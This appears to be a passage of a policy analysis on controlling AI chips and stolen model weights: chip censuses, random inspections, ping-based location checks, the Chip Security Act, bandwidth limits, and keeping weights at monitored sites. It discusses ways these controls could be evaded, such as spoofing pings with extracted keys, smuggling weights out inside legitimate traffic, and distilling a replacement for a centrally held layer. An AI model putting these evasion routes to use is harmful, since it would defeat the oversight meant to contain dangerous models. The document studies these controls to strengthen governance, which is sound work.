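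Splitting the chips up also risks discovery, because every site needs a lease, a power supply and people who might talk. If each of the 100 sites had a 1% chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others, investigators would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. With 12,500 eight-GPU servers, each at its own site, they would almost certainly find some even if the chance for each were only 0.1%. But each discovery would remove just 8 of the 100,000 H100e, unless it led investigators to other sites.

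## What can be done about the chips that remain outside?

A chip without refusal rules will run any model its owner loads. Governments can find such chips, move them into monitored buildings, fit them with enforcement hardware, or buy and destroy them. All of these steps require physical access to the chip and usually the owner's cooperation. Developers can also make such chips less useful by keeping the weights, or an essential part of them, in a few guarded places.

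### A census of existing chips

Aarne and Petrie would start with a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registries. They expect it to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold most data-centre chips and already have to keep records for export controls. They would require registration even for fairly small numbers of chips. A registry costs little to run and makes it easier to impose stricter oversight later if old chips prove more dangerous than expected.

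Sales records show who bought a chip, but not who has it now. Scher and colleagues would therefore compare owners' declarations with several years of records from chipmakers, distributors and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. To go undetected, a false declaration would have to match the records of several companies. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government might pressure companies under its control to falsify their records.

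The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for registering chips, starting with the largest clusters. The table also lists the methods they rate as very useful for finding clusters of each size within a country.

| Deadline | Clusters to register (H100e) | Very useful methods |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellite images, interviews |
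| Day 10 | More than 1,000 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| Day 100 | More than 100 | Mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, sting operations, watching the black market |
| Year 2 | More than 16 | Mandatory reporting, payments to owners, sting operations, watching the black market |
| Never | Single chips | None |

Large clusters contain most of the world's AI chips, so most chips would be on the register within days. Registering large clusters first makes sense for preventing large training runs. But someone with stolen weights and one eight-GPU server would never have to register, and a cluster of 50 H100s could run hundreds of agents for up to two years before it had to register.

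MIRI's researchers want inspectors to locate chips in person because they doubt that remote methods would work on existing hardware. Scher and colleagues note that current chips lack tracking firmware, and that owners could decline an update that added it. Governments could bundle tracking with essential security patches, but Scher and colleagues expect this to work mainly on individuals. Someone running a stolen model on an old server with no internet connection has little need for them. Scher and Thiergart add that physical inspections could begin immediately, while secure remote checks would probably need new chips or an extra processor beside each old one.

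They also argue for tracking the chips instead of searching for secret data centres. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state that already had the chips could probably hide one.

### What random inspections can catch

Inspectors can use a register to choose chips at random. For chips that do not enforce the rules, Aarne and Petrie propose visits to check that the registered owner still has the chip and has not made it part of a powerful unregistered cluster. Other inspectors would visit data centres to look for unregistered clusters.

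If inspectors check a fraction p of the chips and n of them are compromised, the chance of catching at least one is

P(at least one caught) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This formula gives the 63% chance, mentioned earlier, of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised new devices by testing one in 1,000. In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie mislabel that figure as the probability of sampling none of them, which is 37%.

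The formula also works for old chips on the register when an owner has secretly moved some of them elsewhere and inspectors ask to see individual chips at random.

| Chips moved | Chance of discovery, checking 1 in 1,000 | Chance of discovery, checking 1 in 100 | Share to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 8% | 31% |
| 128 | 12% | 72% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |
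| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 0.03% |

Checking one chip in 100 would almost certainly expose the loss of 1,000 chips, but it would usually miss the loss of a single server. It also works only for chips on the register, because inspectors can't select a smuggled chip that nobody declared, however many they check.

Even a successful visit shows only where a chip is and who controls it that day. An old chip lacks the trustworthy log of its work that an enforcing chip could keep. Aarne and Petrie suggest installing tamper-resistant cameras to watch clusters between visits. Cameras can show that nobody has removed or opened a machine, but not which model it is running.

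### Moving, buying and retrofitting old chips

Under the MIRI treaty, data centres with more than 10,000 H100e could usually stay where they are, with added monitoring. Owners of clusters smaller than 1,000 H100e would have to move their chips to monitored sites, but could still own and use them for permitted work. To encourage cooperation, governments could subsidize the electricity or buy the chips. They could also buy broken chips cheaply and destroy them so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere.

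Monitored sites work even for chips with no security features, because people and equipment in the building enforce the rules. But inspectors need continuing physical access, and someone who already plans to run a stolen model has good reason to keep their chips elsewhere.

Scher and Thiergart would retrofit old chips to enforce the locks by adding the secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure of the flexHEG design. The processor could record what is in the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. It can be much slower than the AI chip because it only does the checking, while the original hardware still does the model's arithmetic. An A100 could therefore be retrofitted in principle, although it has no TEE of its own.

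There is little published evidence about which chips could be retrofitted in practice. The new processor would have to control every route by which data enters or leaves, and the enclosure would have to let heat out. Whole servers in known data centres would probably be the easiest to retrofit, since one enclosure could surround the GPUs, the CPU and the links between them. Dense racks with dozens of linked GPUs would probably need their own design. Millions of gaming cards in private homes are poor candidates, and owners of smuggled chips would first have to admit having them. Aarne and Petrie hope only that "some fraction" of existing chips could be recalled and retrofitted.

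Scher and Thiergart estimate that retrofits have a lead time of one to three years, while new chips with stronger security would take two to five years to be designed and make up most of the stock. The cost of retrofits is uncertain. The developers of the 2024 proof of concept aimed for less than $5,000 a unit. At $5,000, fitting one to each of the million A100s and A800s sold since 2022 would cost about $5 billion, while fitting one to each eight-GPU server would cost around $640 million. A version that could resist attacks by a state would probably cost more.

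### Overseeing the factories

Controls on factories don't affect existing chips, but they can stop the stock of chips outside from growing. This matters because each quarter chipmakers now sell the computing power of about 9 million H100s, nearly 30 times that of all the A100s and A800s sold since 2022.

Aarne and Petrie propose registering chip factories and some of the machines inside them. Inspectors would visit at random to check that production lines were not making unregistered AI chips and that each machine was still on its registered line. In factories that make the security processors, some machines might be locked to the approved design, so that making anything else would require permission from an international representative.

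A country with its own chip industry could still leave the arrangement. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no technical mechanism would stop it from making powerful chips without the agreed protections, so governments would have to keep renegotiating which chips need them. Factory oversight would therefore work best while few countries could make advanced chips.

### Checking a chip's location remotely

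Ping-based location verification would let regulators check on exported chips without visiting them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how it works. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. The server measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond,

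distance in km ≤ 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km. That rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but they cannot make it look closer. Satellite positioning is less suitable because its signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls and smugglers can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

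The most thorough recent assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published in September 2026. It concludes that location checks would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also warns that significant shortcomings in the methods have received too little attention.

In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise said the team had compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating chips electronically. Only pings and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. CSET therefore recommends a central ping system run by a certified third party, with inspectors following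 up on suspicious results. One organization would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales.

An earlier paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, was more optimistic about cost. *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It also recommended a central chip registry to go with the system.

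Pings depend on the secret key that proves a chip's identity. If a smuggler extracts the key, a cheap computer near the landmark can answer the pings while the real chip runs in another country. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying GPUs by small physical differences instead. Recognizing a GPU this way should be easier than deriving a decryption key from its fingerprint, because a match only has to be close. Their method correctly recognized up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests, but such tests are weak evidence that it could tell millions of similar chips apart.

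A regulator can know where a chip is without controlling what it runs. A GPU in its approved building in Malaysia can answer every location check while running stolen weights, and its owner can rent it over the internet to someone in a third country. If the chip stops responding, the regulator learns that something may be wrong, but the chip keeps working. Aarne and Petrie suggest combining location checks with renewable operating licences so that a misplaced chip would eventually shut down, but this works only on chips built to require a licence.

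### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require some form of location checking through the Chip Security Act. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed including the Act and other chip measures in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach the measures, and that Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, the combined text was still awaited and Congress had not voted on it.

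According to Faisal, the Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to impose either location tracking or inventory checks on exported advanced AI chips. The exact requirements depend on the final wording. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement and allowed several methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that an owner who expects an audit can move incriminating equipment beforehand. The objection is sound, but random or very short-notice visits would reduce the problem.

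The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, said in March that the tracking might not be feasible. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a report that NVIDIA representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could do it. Foster said they put nothing in writing. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

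Even a well-run system would cover only part of the stock of chips. The March version covers chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Only about 18% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. Chips already abroad might escape the requirement if nobody moved or resold them, and it would not apply to Huawei's chips at all.

The Act was also not meant to control how buyers use their chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes a clause from an earlier version saying that the law does not require mechanisms that would hinder a chip, such as a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". If the final text keeps this clause, the Act would help investigators find smuggled chips but would not require any chip to block stolen models.

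Another measure in the package, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment. This could slow the growth of China's stock of chips that do not enforce the locks, without affecting those already in use.

### Limits on links between chips

Inspectors could also enforce the limits on network links that Scher and Thiergart propose, which leave each group of 128 chips only enough outside bandwidth for text. Cameras and inspections would show whether anyone had changed the equipment, so the chips need no new features.

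Their example uses Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. In a common form of training, each group works on different data and then shares its gradients, the numbers that indicate how to adjust each weight. At 16 bits per number, that is 810 GB every 6.2 seconds, or about 131 GB/s in each direction. A group that is reading prompts needs only about 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, this comes to

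40,000 × 17 ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes per second, or 85 KB/s.

Ordinary training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. Newer methods might let groups exchange a hundredth as much data, a hundredth as often, which would cut the requirement to about 13 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 125 KB/s, which would make even this kind of training roughly 100 times slower.

The same limit barely affects someone running a stolen model. A group of 128 H200s can run about a thousand agents, which together write about 17,000 tokens a second. Sending out all of that text would take 36 KB/s. Incoming text could need more than 125 KB/s if it were uncompressed and all came from outside, but text compresses well and agents spend much of their time rereading their own work.

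Loading the model would be harder, because a 500 GB file would take 46 days to arrive at 125 KB/s. Legitimate users would face the same delay, so Scher and Thiergart would allow a short period of fast transfer every 48 hours or so. A thief could load the weights during that period unless inspectors examined what came in.

Limiting chips to smaller groups might not stop owners from running large models. Four 80 GB A100s have 320 GB of memory, too little for the trillion-parameter example at 4 bits, but the owner could put half the model in each of two groups and pass intermediate results between them. If each token requires sending 5,000 16-bit numbers, the 125 KB/s link can carry 12.5 tokens a second. That is far too slow for training but similar to the speed of a CPU server for one user, although an 8,000-token prompt would take more than ten minutes to cross the link. Owners of newer chips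 may not need to split the model, since four B300s have 1,152 GB of memory.

Link limits are useful for preventing secret training on known chips, but owners of hidden chips would not install them. The limits are also much less useful after a leak.

### Keeping the weights in a few monitored places

Measures that protect the weights can work while covering far fewer of the world's chips. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising option is to keep a model's weights in the data centre where it was trained, and perhaps a few others. If no copy leaves those sites, inspectors there can know about every running copy, however many old GPUs exist elsewhere.

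The inspectors could also require an approved classifier, a small program that checks requests and answers for forbidden uses. Scher and Thiergart expect it to add less than 10% to the cost of running the model. The classifier might not need to catch every violation, since serious misuse would probably take many requests and catching one of them could be enough to start an investigation.

The weakness is that a few sites must stay secure against everyone, including the people who run them. The developer's employees or the host government could copy the weights, so outsiders would need to verify the security continuously. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing this could take one to five years, and note that protection against the most capable states may take many years.

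Limits on outgoing data would slow a theft, but a busy site sends out a lot of legitimate text. A million agents writing 20 tokens a second produce about 42 MB/s at 17 bits per token. If a thief could disguise the weights as 1% of that traffic, sending out the 500 GB file would take about two weeks. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that thieves might compress weights to about one bit per parameter and repair some of the damage by retraining. The file would then be 125 GB and take less than four days to send.

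Centralization also has commercial drawbacks. It rules out delivering encrypted weights to customers' own machines, the service that NVIDIA and Cohere describe. Developers that rent chips from several cloud companies would have to serve the protected model from only a few of the sites they use. Developers could accept these limits more easily for one especially dangerous model than for everything they sell.

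### Running one essential part centrally

A less restrictive idea is to keep only part of the model at a monitored site. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a central data centre could run one layer while chips elsewhere ran the rest. Every request would have to pass through the centre, so overseers would know about all use of the model without monitoring most of the hardware.

The centre could be fairly small. If it did 2% of the work for a million agents that needed 32,000 H100s in total, it would need about 640 of them. The network would be a bigger burden. If each token were sent as 5,000 16-bit numbers, a thousand agents that each read 160 tokens and write 20 every second would send 1.8 GB/s to the centre and receive as much back. Distance would also add delay, because light in optical fibre takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km and back. With a centre that far away, a model that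 normally writes 20 tokens a second to each user would slow to about 17.

Overseers would also see intermediate numbers instead of readable requests. Scher and Thiergart propose that operators send the original text and the model's answers as well. The centre could then run the complete model on a small sample to check that the text and the numbers match.

Scher and Thiergart call the idea speculative because it works only if the missing layer is very hard to copy or replace. Operators would see the layer's inputs and outputs, which they could use to train a substitute. At the rate above, a thousand agents would provide about 15 billion examples a day. Li and colleagues acknowledged a similar weakness in LLA, where an attacker could use distillation to replace the locked block. With a good enough substitute, an operator could run the whole model on outside chips without the centre seeing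 their requests. Keeping more of the model at the centre would make this harder but would need more monitored chips.

### Watching for signs of use

If the weights escape, investigators can look for their effects, even without a register of every chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest interacting with AI systems to test their abilities, and watching economic and financial data for unexplained gains from automation. If a company sells access to a stolen model, investigators could buy access and compare its answers with the original's. They could also interview data-centre staff and offer protection to whistleblowers.

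These signs appear only after someone has started using the model, and are easier to see when the use is large and public. They may also be ambiguous, because open-weight models are now good enough that a sudden increase in automated fraud, for example, would not show that anyone had stolen a closed model. Use inside a government or company is even harder to detect, because outsiders cannot test the system. Scher and Thiergart would rely on spies, cyber-espionage and informants for such cases, but a person running one private copy might have no colleagues who could inform on them.
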